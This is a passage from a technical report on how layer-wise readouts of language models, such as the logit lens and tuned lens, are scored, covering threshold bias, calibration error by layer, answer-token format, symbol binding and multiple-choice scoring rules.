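$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log p_\ell(y \mid x) - m_\ell(y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question and $m_\ell(y)$ is the mean log-probability of label $y$ at layer $\ell$ over the dataset. For two labels, this is the same as using the mean log-odds as the decision threshold, which is also 2 in the example.

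### What the median rule assumes

Cutting at the median assigns each of two labels to half of the questions, which is right only if each label is correct for half of them. Suppose 70% of the reviews in a set of reviews are negative, and a readout ranks every negative review above every positive one. The median rule still labels only 50% of the reviews as negative, so it mislabels 20% of all the reviews and the score cannot exceed 80%. A readout that is pure noise scores 50% on the same reviews under the same rule.

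The ceiling is the same for the middle layer and the output, since both answer the same questions. It mainly shrinks the difference between them. The gap between a readout that orders the questions perfectly and one that orders them at random falls from 50 points on balanced data to 30. But the rule also stops a readout from scoring 70% by always answering "Negative".

Halawi and colleagues state that they assume balanced labels and report enforcing this by sampling the labels of the worked examples with equal probability. This balances the examples in the prompt, but not necessarily the questions being scored, which determine the median. An experimenter can sample equal numbers of questions for each label or, if the label shares are known, set the threshold at the matching percentile. If 70% of the reviews are negative, that is the 30th percentile of the probability of "Negative".

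The rule also requires the test questions as a group. It doesn't use their individual answers, but it does use the fact that half of them are true. With one true and one false statement, for example, a readout only has to rank the two correctly. A model that answers one question at a time has no median to compare with. High threshold-corrected accuracy at layer 16 therefore shows that the layer ranks the questions well, but the model might not answer that many correctly if it stopped there. To support a claim about stopping early, the experimenter would have to set the threshold using separate questions and apply it unchanged.

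A single median cut-off can also remove only the average bias across prompts. If each question comes with its own worked examples, each prompt may bias the labels differently. Contextual calibration can handle this case because it runs the content-free input through every prompt.

The final output needs the same correction as the middle layer, whichever method is used. The table gives two made-up cases. It shows the accuracy of the middle layer and the output under each treatment, with the log-odds for true and false statements in brackets.

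| Middle layer | Output | Neither corrected | Only middle corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 2) | 50% and 50% | 100% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| (3, 1) | (2, −2) | 50% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

In the top row, correcting only the middle layer gives it a 50-point advantage. In the bottom row, the output has no bias, and leaving the middle layer uncorrected makes the late layers look 50 points better. In both rows the two layers order the statements equally well. Halawi and colleagues apply the correction to the full model too, so their comparisons, including the one with false demonstrations, avoid the error in the top row.

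Correcting both layers' readouts changes what the comparison measures, from the answers each layer would produce to how well each separates the questions. The uncorrected answers still matter because users receive them, and bias makes more of them wrong. Publishing both corrected and uncorrected figures lets readers tell how much of a difference between layers comes from the threshold.

### Good order with a bad threshold

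Some models that do not process language show this split clearly. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels. It applied each model's original output step, here called the decoder, to every layer, as the logit lens does. For comparison, it also trained a separate copy of the decoder for each layer.

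Rezaei Balef and colleagues ran their main tests on 49 datasets with two classes and reported AUROC and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. From the middle layers on, the original decoder had the same AUROC as the decoders trained for each layer, but substantially lower balanced accuracy. Its balanced accuracy jumped at a later layer, after its AUROC was already high.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the original decoder's middle-layer predictions "poorly calibrated" and the late jump a calibration stage. In this report's terms, most of this must be a misplaced threshold, because with two classes a wrong temperature changes no answers and so can't lower balanced accuracy. Unequal class sizes can lower it, but the separately trained decoders did better on the same datasets.

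The same models show a similar pattern when they predict numbers instead of classes. In the final layers, the rank correlation between predictions and true values had levelled off while the errors kept shrinking, so the scale of the predictions was still changing after their order had settled.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Tabular models are much smaller, have a fixed set of classes instead of a vocabulary, and learn from synthetic tables. The tabular results do show that a transformer's middle layers can rank cases as well as a trained decoder allows, while the original decoder still puts many of them on the wrong side of the classification threshold. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the answer appears in a later layer than it does.

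### Confidence by layer

Confidence is the probability that a readout gives to the answer it picks. Good confidence calibration means that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

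$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, so bins with more predictions get more weight. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

The True-or-False example shows how loosely ECE and accuracy are connected. These values use ten equal bins:

| Treatment | Log-odds (true, false) | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
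|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 50% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Divide by 10 | (0.3, 0.1) | 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Subtract 2 | (1, −1) | 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Subtract 2, then multiply by 4 | (4, −4) | 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Dividing by 10 removes most of the calibration error, but the readout still gives the same answer for every input. Subtracting 2 makes every answer correct, but the ECE is five times as high as after dividing by 10, because the readout's confidence is now too low. A low ECE at a middle layer is therefore no evidence that the layer's readout is accurate.

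Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across the layers of several language models. Their main test was MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on 57 subjects. In Phi-2, accuracy stayed near 25% until about layer 22, then rose and settled by about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the last layer, 31. Two Llama models and Mistral-7B showed similar trends. Joshi and colleagues describe the rise and fall in ECE as a period of overconfidence followed by a "confidence correction phase".

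Accuracy was about the same at layers 26, 28 and 31, so comparing only accuracy would show little change over the last five layers, although a plot of the probability of the correct answer could show much more. It is harder to establish whether the model itself is overconfident at layer 28, because the probabilities come from applying the output matrix to a state that the model would have processed further, and the model doesn't use those probabilities. Joshi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on image models, which found the best calibration in the middle layers and worse calibration towards the end. That work used trained classifiers as readouts, so the difference may come from the readout as well as the type of model.

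They also tried to change the confidence directly. For Phi-2, they averaged the directions in which the hidden state moved over the last three layers and added a small multiple of that average to the residual stream. This lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, and a direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects. The method did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. In at least one model, then, confidence can change while the answers stay the same, as happens when the temperature changes in the example.

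It is unclear whether the study scored the whole vocabulary or only the four answer letters. Its formal definition takes the top token in the whole vocabulary as the answer, which should put the accuracy of the early layers close to zero. But the 25% in Phi-2 is the chance level for four options, which suggests that the scoring was restricted to the four letters.

A later study supports this suspicion. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models whether news articles were real or fake, with the answers labelled A and B. They applied Joshi and colleagues' definition to the whole vocabulary. Accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, and the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word. After that, ECE rose and fell as it had on MMLU.

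Singh and colleagues also computed confidence over A and B alone, rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one. This choice matters a lot in the middle layers. Suppose a layer gives "the" 0.30, A 0.004 and B 0.001. The answer over the whole vocabulary is "the", which is wrong, with a confidence of 0.30, while the answer over the two letters is A, which may be right, with a confidence of 0.80. The published comparison of the two definitions covers only the last layer, where the letters should already have most of the probability. Even there, the two definitions gave noticeably different values for Mistral-7B on one set of articles, with an ECE of 0.048 over the vocabulary and 0.101 over the letters.

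In the main experiment, fake news was rewritten in the style of a reputable newspaper and real news in that of a tabloid. The final accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on one dataset fell from 87% to 37% under the most damaging rewrite, while confidence under these attacks stayed near 0.95, so ECE rose sharply. A change in ECE between two conditions, or two layers, can thus come entirely from a change in accuracy. Label bias alone can't account for the 37%, because a model that called every article fake would still score about 50% on a balanced set.

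*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of many languages, uses ECE by layer in yet another sense. It takes the probability that an earlier layer gives to the final layer's answer, even if the earlier layer ranks another answer higher, and compares that probability with whether the final answer is correct.

Suppose the final layer picks B, which is wrong, while layer 25 assigns a probability of 0.6 to C, the right answer, and 0.2 to B. Layer 25 is then right with a confidence of 0.6 under Joshi and colleagues' method, but wrong with a confidence of 0.2 under Zhou and colleagues' method.

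| Study | Whose answer counts as right or wrong | Tokens that share the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | The layer's own | Whole vocabulary by definition, but the early accuracy suggests the four letters |
| Singh and colleagues | The layer's own | Whole vocabulary, and separately A and B alone |
| Zhou and colleagues | The final layer's | Whole vocabulary |

The curves from these studies have different shapes partly for this reason. For English questions, Zhou and colleagues found that ECE kept falling through the last layer, with no late peak. Under their definition, an early layer that gives the final answer almost no probability has an ECE close to the model's final accuracy, which is 61% for English questions in LLaMA3. ECE therefore has to start high and fall as the final answer gains probability.

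For most other languages, ECE was lowest slightly before the end, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer on one set of questions and tested it on another. The results below are averages over 15 languages. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than one label from another.

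| Source of confidence | LLaMA3: ECE | LLaMA3: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Final layer with a fitted temperature | 23.4% | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.68 |
| Best earlier layer | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |

The fitted temperature left AUROC unchanged in both models, as expected. In Aya, which is overconfident in every language, it also reduced ECE more than switching to an earlier layer did. The earlier layer is slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, so its lower ECE probably comes more from less extreme probabilities than from better information.

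For LLaMA3, by contrast, using one temperature for all languages didn't help, but using the earlier layer raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. Rescaling the final confidence by a single temperature could not have done this, so the earlier layer's probabilities contain additional information about whether the final answer is right. Accuracy is 43.2% in all three LLaMA3 rows because they all use the final layer's answers. The study therefore can't show whether the earlier layer's own answers would have been correct more often.

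## Which position and which answer tokens are read

A layer holds one hidden state for each token of the prompt, and a layer readout decodes one of them, usually the last. The experimenter then looks up the scores of a few answer tokens, such as "A" and "B". If the layer holds the answer at another position, or in a form other than those tokens, the readout will miss it, even after correction for bias.

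### One question in three formats

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model can tell which city the Statue of Liberty is in. There are at least three ways to ask:

| Format | End of the prompt | Next token if the model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, with New York City as option B | "Answer:" | " B" |
| Sentence to complete | "The Statue of Liberty is located in" | " New" |
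| Question to a chat model | "Where is the Statue of Liberty?" | Perhaps "The", as in "The Statue of Liberty is in New York City" |

Suppose also that the model has identified the city by layer 15 but done nothing else. With four lettered options, the readout at that layer is still at chance, because the model has not yet matched the city to its letter. In the sentence format, " New" may already rank first, so the question counts as right. It would also count as right if the model were about to write "New Orleans". In the chat format, the readout at the end of the prompt predicts how the reply will begin, so " New" may not rank high there at any layer, including the last, even though the model goes on to answer correctly.

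Reading one token too late is also a mistake, because the correct position is the last token before the answer. If the experimenter adds " B" to the prompt and reads the state at that token, the distribution is over what follows the letter, such as a line break. That state also starts as the vector for " B", so on a model whose early layers echo the input token, as BLOOM's do under the logit lens, the first layer would appear to predict whichever answer the experimenter added.

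### Spaces, capitals and first tokens

In many vocabularies, "B" and " B" are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares scoring multiple-choice questions with each. Tokenizers normally join the space in "Answer: B" to the letter, so the token to look up after "Answer:" is " B". The version without a space fits a prompt that ends in an opening bracket. An experimenter who looks up the wrong version may be comparing tokens the model would never have produced, and training gives little reason for their ranking to be informative.

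The same applies to capitalization. In Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that one of the top-ranked options at the middle layers was sometimes lowercase. In one sentiment example, " positive" and "positive", which differ only in the leading space, took the top two places at several late layers.

Adding up the probabilities of all the versions of a word can change which answer ranks first. Suppose a layer gives " positive" 0.10, "positive" 0.02, " negative" 0.08 and " Negative" 0.06. Comparing only the lower-case versions with a leading space puts "positive" ahead by 0.10 to 0.08, but adding up all the versions puts "negative" ahead by 0.14 to 0.12. Reading a single version can also understate a middle layer's support for an answer relative to the output's, if the output puts most of its probability on that version while the middle layer spreads its probability over several. The list of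 versions should be the same for the layer and the output.

Longer answers are also harder to score, because a readout gives a distribution over only one token. A common solution is to score only the answer's first token. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) do this with the logit lens for open-ended questions about images in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. They use the first token of the reference answer, skipping any leading space. If a question has several accepted answers, they score each one and keep the best result. This method is practical, but it can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token, and accepting several first tokens makes an accidental match more likely.

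The first token of a multi-token answer is also unusually hard to predict. Gupta and colleagues gave four models factual prompts with answers of one, two or three tokens, and used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each correct token reached a given rank. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, one-token answers reached that rank at around layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer reached it at about layer 25. For three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens reached it at around layers 27, 20 and 12.

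An answer's later tokens appear at earlier layers than its first token because the preceding tokens are already in the text. For example, "York" is easy to predict after "New". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes more layers because the model must also predict the words that will complete the answer.

The figures for the three positions in three-token answers come from 409, 846 and 924 prompts, so the differences between them partly reflect different questions. The main analysis also includes only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, later tokens still tended to appear sooner than the first, but longer answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. Answer length therefore can't fully explain the ten-layer gap. Still, comparing a dataset of one-token answers with a dataset of longer ones may show a difference in depth that has little to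 do with the subject matter.

### Gathering the options and choosing between them

Most accuracy comparisons avoid long answers by giving the model a fixed set of short labels. Gupta and colleagues followed such labels through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on four tasks. The models answered MMLU questions with A, B, C or D, judged the sentiment of a text, decided whether one sentence follows from another, and decided whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each prompt began with four worked examples. At every layer, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find each label's rank in the whole vocabulary, then averaged that rank over the questions.

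All the valid labels, right or wrong, moved into the top ranks together, usually within the first half of the layers. The models selected among them only after that. The defaults to "A" and "positive" mentioned earlier appeared in this second phase, and on MMLU the leading label kept changing from layer to layer.

On this account, a middle layer scores near zero under the strict scoring rule until the labels reach the top ranks. Even after that, it may score little better than chance under option-restricted scoring.

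Gupta and colleagues also tested the two phases without the lens, using activation patching. This method saves a hidden state from one run of the model, substitutes it for the corresponding state in another run, and observes how the output changes. They saved a state from a sentiment question and substituted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. Both the saved state and the one it replaced were at the position that produces the answer.

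If the replacement happened in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. The later layers could gather the MMLU options again because they could still attend to the rest of the MMLU prompt. If the replacement happened after a certain layer, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

The tuned lens gives a separate estimate of where this change happens, the first layer at which the top four tokens are exactly A, B, C and D, or the top two are exactly "positive" and "negative". This estimate matched the patching result in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B it came too late because other tokens also ranked near the top: "neutral", which was not an option, on the sentiment task, and lower-case letters on MMLU.

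The patching test is better evidence for the first phase than for the second. It measures which task's labels the model uses, but not whether it picks the right one. A transferred state that produces "positive" might contain a finished judgment of the review, or only the information that a sentiment label comes next. The evidence that models choose late therefore comes mostly from the tuned lens.

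It therefore matters whether the lens distorts the early layers. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks because frequent tokens dominate the lens's early predictions. First, they compared each token's average probability at a layer with its average at the output. The tuned lens's averages closely matched the output's, but the logit lens's did not. This suggests that the tuned lens has little overall bias, though an unbiased readout can still decode very little from a layer.

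For the second check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in the early layers. They add that a faulty training objective should produce too many common tokens at every layer, since each layer's translator is trained separately with the same loss, yet the excess appears only in the early layers. But the early layers may well contain less information than the later ones, and a translator is most likely to predict common tokens when its layer contains little information. Neither check examines answer labels, so neither shows whether the lens ranks "A" and "B" correctly in the middle layers.

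### From an option to its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model has to identify the right option and then produce the letter next to it. Researchers call this second step symbol binding. Several studies have traced it, mostly by examining attention heads, the units within a layer's attention that each copy information between positions.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, gets from the correct answer text to its letter. They identified a small group of heads that promote the correct letter. Their explanation of these heads only partly worked when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

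In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared how a layer's hidden state affects the answer with what the logit lens reads from that state. They took questions that a model answered correctly and moved the correct option, for example from A to B. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from one version into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 or later switched the answer. The logit lens showed the largest gains for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29. So for a few layers, the state already determined the answer, but the letter had not yet gained most of its score.

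The delay depends on the labels. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The model switched abruptly to the correct symbols at layer 29. Patching also showed that the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that, in Olmo, layer 24 may encode the option's place in the list and layer 29 may turn that place into a token.

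An experimenter who checks only the tokens Q, Z, R and X would miss a choice that the middle layers represent as A, B, C or D. Also checking A to D at those layers might partly recover that choice, even though the prompt never defined those letters as answers.

The model's choice can also be present at an earlier position. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using four-option school science questions. They read the states at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (", which followed the line break. To separate the option from its letter, they shuffled the letters, kept the answer texts in place, and tested the same probes again.

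| Position read | Probe scored on the option's place in the list | Probe scored on the option's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails at every layer |
| Tokens just before the answer | Fails in the late layers | Accurate in the late layers |

Before the model represents the third option's letter, the states at the line break can already indicate that this option is correct. A readout of the letter tokens at the end of the prompt would not detect this in the middle layers.

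It is less certain whether the model uses this particular signal. Wong and colleagues transferred only the part of the state that the probe relies on, which had almost no effect on the answer when done at the line break but a large effect when done at the final opening bracket. They acknowledge that a probe may detect a by-product of the model's computation.

A simpler signal had a stronger effect. It appears at the line break after each option and marks whether that option is right. When the correct letter was moved to another option, transferring this signal between options with the same letter restored 87% of the original answer's score in the Llama model and 45% in the Qwen model. Transferring it between options with the same text restored almost none. The signal may therefore help later attention find the letter, but its importance clearly differs between the two models.

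Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe how the choice reaches the last position. In a Llama-3 model, a single attention head in layer 17 is mostly responsible. Before this head acts, the last-position states for different answers largely overlap in the three dimensions the researchers examined. Afterwards, the states form four separate clusters, one for each option. The head copies the identity of whichever option it attends to, and a passage arguing for a wrong option can redirect its attention. The researchers found the same mechanism in four model families.

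Choosing questions by the model's final output can make it look as if the model had the right answer and then lost it. For their patching tests on factual questions, Sun and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the persuasive passage and wrongly with it. The output therefore scores 0% on these questions when the passage is present. A readout taken before layer 17 could score higher by chance, even if the last position never held the right answer.

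A poor letter readout in an early layer can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has not yet assigned a letter to its answer. One way to tell which is to ask a question that requires no knowledge. Wiegreffe and colleagues used prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tested named the colour with perfect accuracy when there were no letters, so any failure on the lettered version comes from the format. One Olmo model learned the format suddenly, going from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

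In the finished Olmo model, layer 24 was decisive both for these trivial questions and for a much harder test of choosing how a passage continues. The letters also gained most at largely the same layers across tasks. If the letter appears at the same depth however hard the question is, that depth probably reflects letter assignment more than knowledge. The sudden jump in accuracy that Aravindan and Kejriwal found in Qwen3-4B could have the same cause, although nobody seems to have run the colour task on that model.

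A poor letter readout is thus weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer. It doesn't show that the layer has the answer either, since a model may identify the right option late. Experimenters can check by running the colour task in the same format, shuffling the letters, or reading other positions with a probe. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which probes for the correct option at the end of the prompt, warns that a negative result shows only that the chosen probe failed with that prompt at that position. The study uses different prompt templates for its knowledge and reasoning tasks, so any difference in depth between the tasks could come from the templates.

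### When the mix of tokens looks like a difference in depth

Comparing datasets carries a related risk, because the model may have to predict different kinds of tokens in each. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its experiments disturb layers instead of reading them out, but the problem comes from how researchers average the scores.

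They compared worked solutions to maths problems with Wikipedia articles. In one run they blended the output of each layer in the first third of the model with the average state for that position, giving the average a weight of 20%. In another run they did this to the last third. The damage $D$ is the resulting loss of accuracy, and the quantity of interest is

$$\big(D_{\text{early}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{early}}^{\text{Wikipedia}}\big) - \big(D_{\text{late}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{late}}^{\text{Wikipedia}}\big).$$

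A positive value seems to mean that early layers matter more for maths. In the main test, which scored predictions three tokens ahead, the value was positive in all five models. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 2.5 percentage points.

The whole effect came from whitespace tokens. In "The answer is 9", for example, the tokenizer makes the space before the number a separate token. Such tokens made up 8.1% of the scored tokens in the maths solutions but 2.5% in the articles. On whitespace tokens alone, the value for Qwen2.5-7B was 52 points. Without them it was −2.5 points, which would suggest the opposite conclusion about maths.

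Li and colleagues found that disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of the positions in the maths solutions, whatever the right token was. Accuracy on whitespace in these solutions rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Disturbing the late layers therefore improved part of the maths score, which made the early layers look more important by comparison. Repeating the experiment on other models did not expose the error, because the mix of tokens was similar each time. Removing whitespace reversed all 14 positive results in the pairs of datasets that Li and colleagues had rated as high or medium risk from the tokens alone.

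Li and colleagues argue that the warning also applies to layer readouts, but their results don't demonstrate this. When they applied the logit lens to undisturbed models, the corresponding late-layer differences were close to zero. The warning could still apply, because Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20.

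Suppose that at layer 10 a readout gets 80% of function words and 10% of content words right in every dataset. Its overall accuracy at that layer is then 52% on a dataset with 60% function words and 24% on one with 20%. The first dataset seems to need fewer layers only because more of its words are function words.

An experimenter can avoid this error by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of token, or by weighting the kinds the same way in both datasets. When a layer and the output are compared on the same questions, both are scored on the same mix of tokens. The mix matters when an experimenter compares the gap between their accuracies across datasets, or attributes that gap to the subject of the questions.

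### When the answer comes later in the text

So far, the answer has been the first token after the prompt. Chat models have extra training to follow instructions, and they may begin with a word like "Sure" or refuse to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the full text of the reply, which a trained classifier identified. These are their results on MMLU, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter:

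| Model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy of the text | Accuracy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

For Llama2 7B, a middle layer with 38% accuracy would score higher than the final output measured by its first token, but lower than the final output measured by its text. The table also shows that the two methods can produce similar accuracies but many different answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the accuracies were almost the same, but the answers differed on about one question in seven.

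Text answers don't score higher than first-token answers on every subject. Llama2 7B refused every question in the MMLU section on moral scenarios, so its text answers scored zero, while the first-token method still picked a letter each time. The prompt's format can also affect the first token more than the text. On survey questions, when the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama2 70B, while the text answers were spread more evenly.

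These models are now old, and the larger ones already had fewer mismatches, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The problem itself comes from where the answer appears. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, varied the prompts and found that text answers were more robust than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust only in a Mistral model, whose first tokens usually matched its text. *Look at the Text* recommends evaluating the text directly.

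A layer readout produces no text, so the advice to read the model's generated text applies only to the final output. To compare the two fairly, the experimenter can let the model write its opening words and then read every layer at the token just before the answer letter. If the reply begins "Sure, the answer is", that token is "is". A refusal contains no answer letter, so the experimenter should report refusals separately. Worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo, given three examples, put nearly all its final probability on the chosen letter. Without examples it did not, although its accuracy was similar.

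The mismatch is much larger in reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. If a 32-layer model writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it performs 16,000 further layer steps in sequence before it answers, whereas a readout from layer 16 at the end of the prompt follows only 16 layer steps. If the written answer is more accurate than the readout, the difference is almost no evidence of what layers 17 to 32 contribute. If it is less accurate, the mistake may have occurred in the written steps, so the drop doesn't show that the late layers damaged the answer.

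One remedy is to make the model answer immediately and compare all the layers at the end of the prompt. This isolates the effect of the late layers, but it no longer measures the answer users would receive. The other remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning and compare all the layers just before the final answer. By then the text may already include "so it must be B", and an early layer can produce the right answer by copying the letter. High accuracy at layer 10 would then show that the answer is easy to copy, not that ten layers are enough to work it out.

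Some researchers take readouts during the reasoning itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to estimate when a model commits to an answer, and checks the results against Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. At the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 reasoning steps. On the other 24.4%, Patchscopes detected a commitment to the answer and the logit lens did not. The study concludes that the logit lens gives a lower bound on commitment.

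That may be right, but a misread format can't explain the disagreement at the final layer. There, the logit lens reproduced the model's next token more than 99% of the time but agreed with Patchscopes on only 74.7% of the steps. Either the state already holds an answer that the model will write later, which a readout of the next token shouldn't be expected to show, or Patchscopes produces some of the answers itself, since it runs the state through further layers.

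## How scores for answer options become an accuracy figure

A layer readout gives a probability for each token the experimenter looks up at a chosen position. A scoring rule uses these probabilities to select one answer option per question. Two rules can select different options from the same layer, and some rules favour different options at different layers.

### Four rules for one question

The CommonsenseQA dataset includes the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and the right answer is the whirlpool bath.

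The letter rule lists the options in the prompt as A to D and picks the letter with the highest probability. The other rules leave the options out of the prompt. The experimenter appends each option to the question in turn and records the probability of each of its tokens, given everything before it. For an option $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a question $x$, the summed score is

$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

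This is the logarithm of the probability of writing out the whole option. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The length-normalized score is the average per token, $S(y \mid x)/n$. The prior-relative score is

$$S(y \mid x) - S(y \mid x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is a short neutral prompt such as "? the answer is:". It measures how much more likely the question makes the option than it already was. To apply any of these rules to a middle layer, the experimenter decodes that layer at each position of the appended option.

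With these invented scores, each rule picks a different option:

| Option | Tokens | Letter probability | Summed | Per token | Summed, neutral prompt | Relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee cup | 2 | 0.20 | −7.0 | **−3.5** | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| B. Whirlpool bath | 3 | 0.25 | −12.0 | −4.0 | −17.0 | **5.0** |
| C. Cup | 1 | **0.30** | −6.5 | −6.5 | −6.0 | −0.5 |
| D. Puddle | 1 | 0.15 | **−6.0** | −6.0 | −9.0 | 3.0 |

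Only the prior-relative score selects the correct option. The letter rule also requires the model to match an option to its letter, so choosing the wrong letter may have a different cause from choosing the wrong text.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use this question to explain why summed scores go wrong. A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, including "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. Any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". They call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

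They compared the rules on 16 test sets, without worked examples in the prompt. The prior-relative score won or tied on most of them for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not on all. These are three results for the largest GPT-3 model, on datasets with four options per question:

| Dataset | Neutral prompt only | Summed | Length-normalized | Relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |
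| ARC Easy | 36.2% | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |

The last three columns differ by 10 to 25 points within a row, even though the model and questions are the same. An experimenter who scored a middle layer by one rule and the output by another could find a gap of that size between two layers that perform equally well.

The first column gives the accuracy of ignoring the question and picking the option that is most likely in general. On OpenBookQA this gets 10.6% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose an early layer returns noise, a middle layer has learned only which phrases are common, and a late layer uses the question. Accuracy by summed score would then fall from 25% to about 11% before rising, even though each of these layers is more informative than the one before.

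It is less clear how much of the trouble with summed scores comes from competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing a dataset of causes and effects. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored text is then the same for every option, so the options' wordings can't compete. Accuracy with summed scores improved in only four of the eight models, and it fell slightly for the largest GPT-3 model, from 85.2% to 83.6%. These figures support a weaker claim than Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main problem.

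*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from synonyms can't have changed the choice if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. An output that gives the top two options 0.60 and 0.25, and everything outside the options 0.10, meets this condition. A middle layer that gives them 0.004 and 0.002 does not, because nearly all the probability is outside the options. Competition may not have changed that layer's choice, but it is harder to rule out than at the output.

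### A right answer ranked 900th

All four rules are forms of option-restricted scoring. Suppose the correct letter, B, ranks 900th in the vocabulary at a middle layer, and A, C and D rank 1,100th, 1,500th and 2,000th. The question counts as right because B ranks above the other three options. If the model stopped at that layer and wrote its top token, it might write "the". A layer could therefore score 90% even if its top token was never an answer letter.

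That 90% would still show that the layer ranks the options well. But comparing it with the accuracy of generated text would be a mistake, because generating an answer is a different task from ranking given options. In the MMLU results for Llama2 7B, the output's own accuracy differed by six points between the two tasks.

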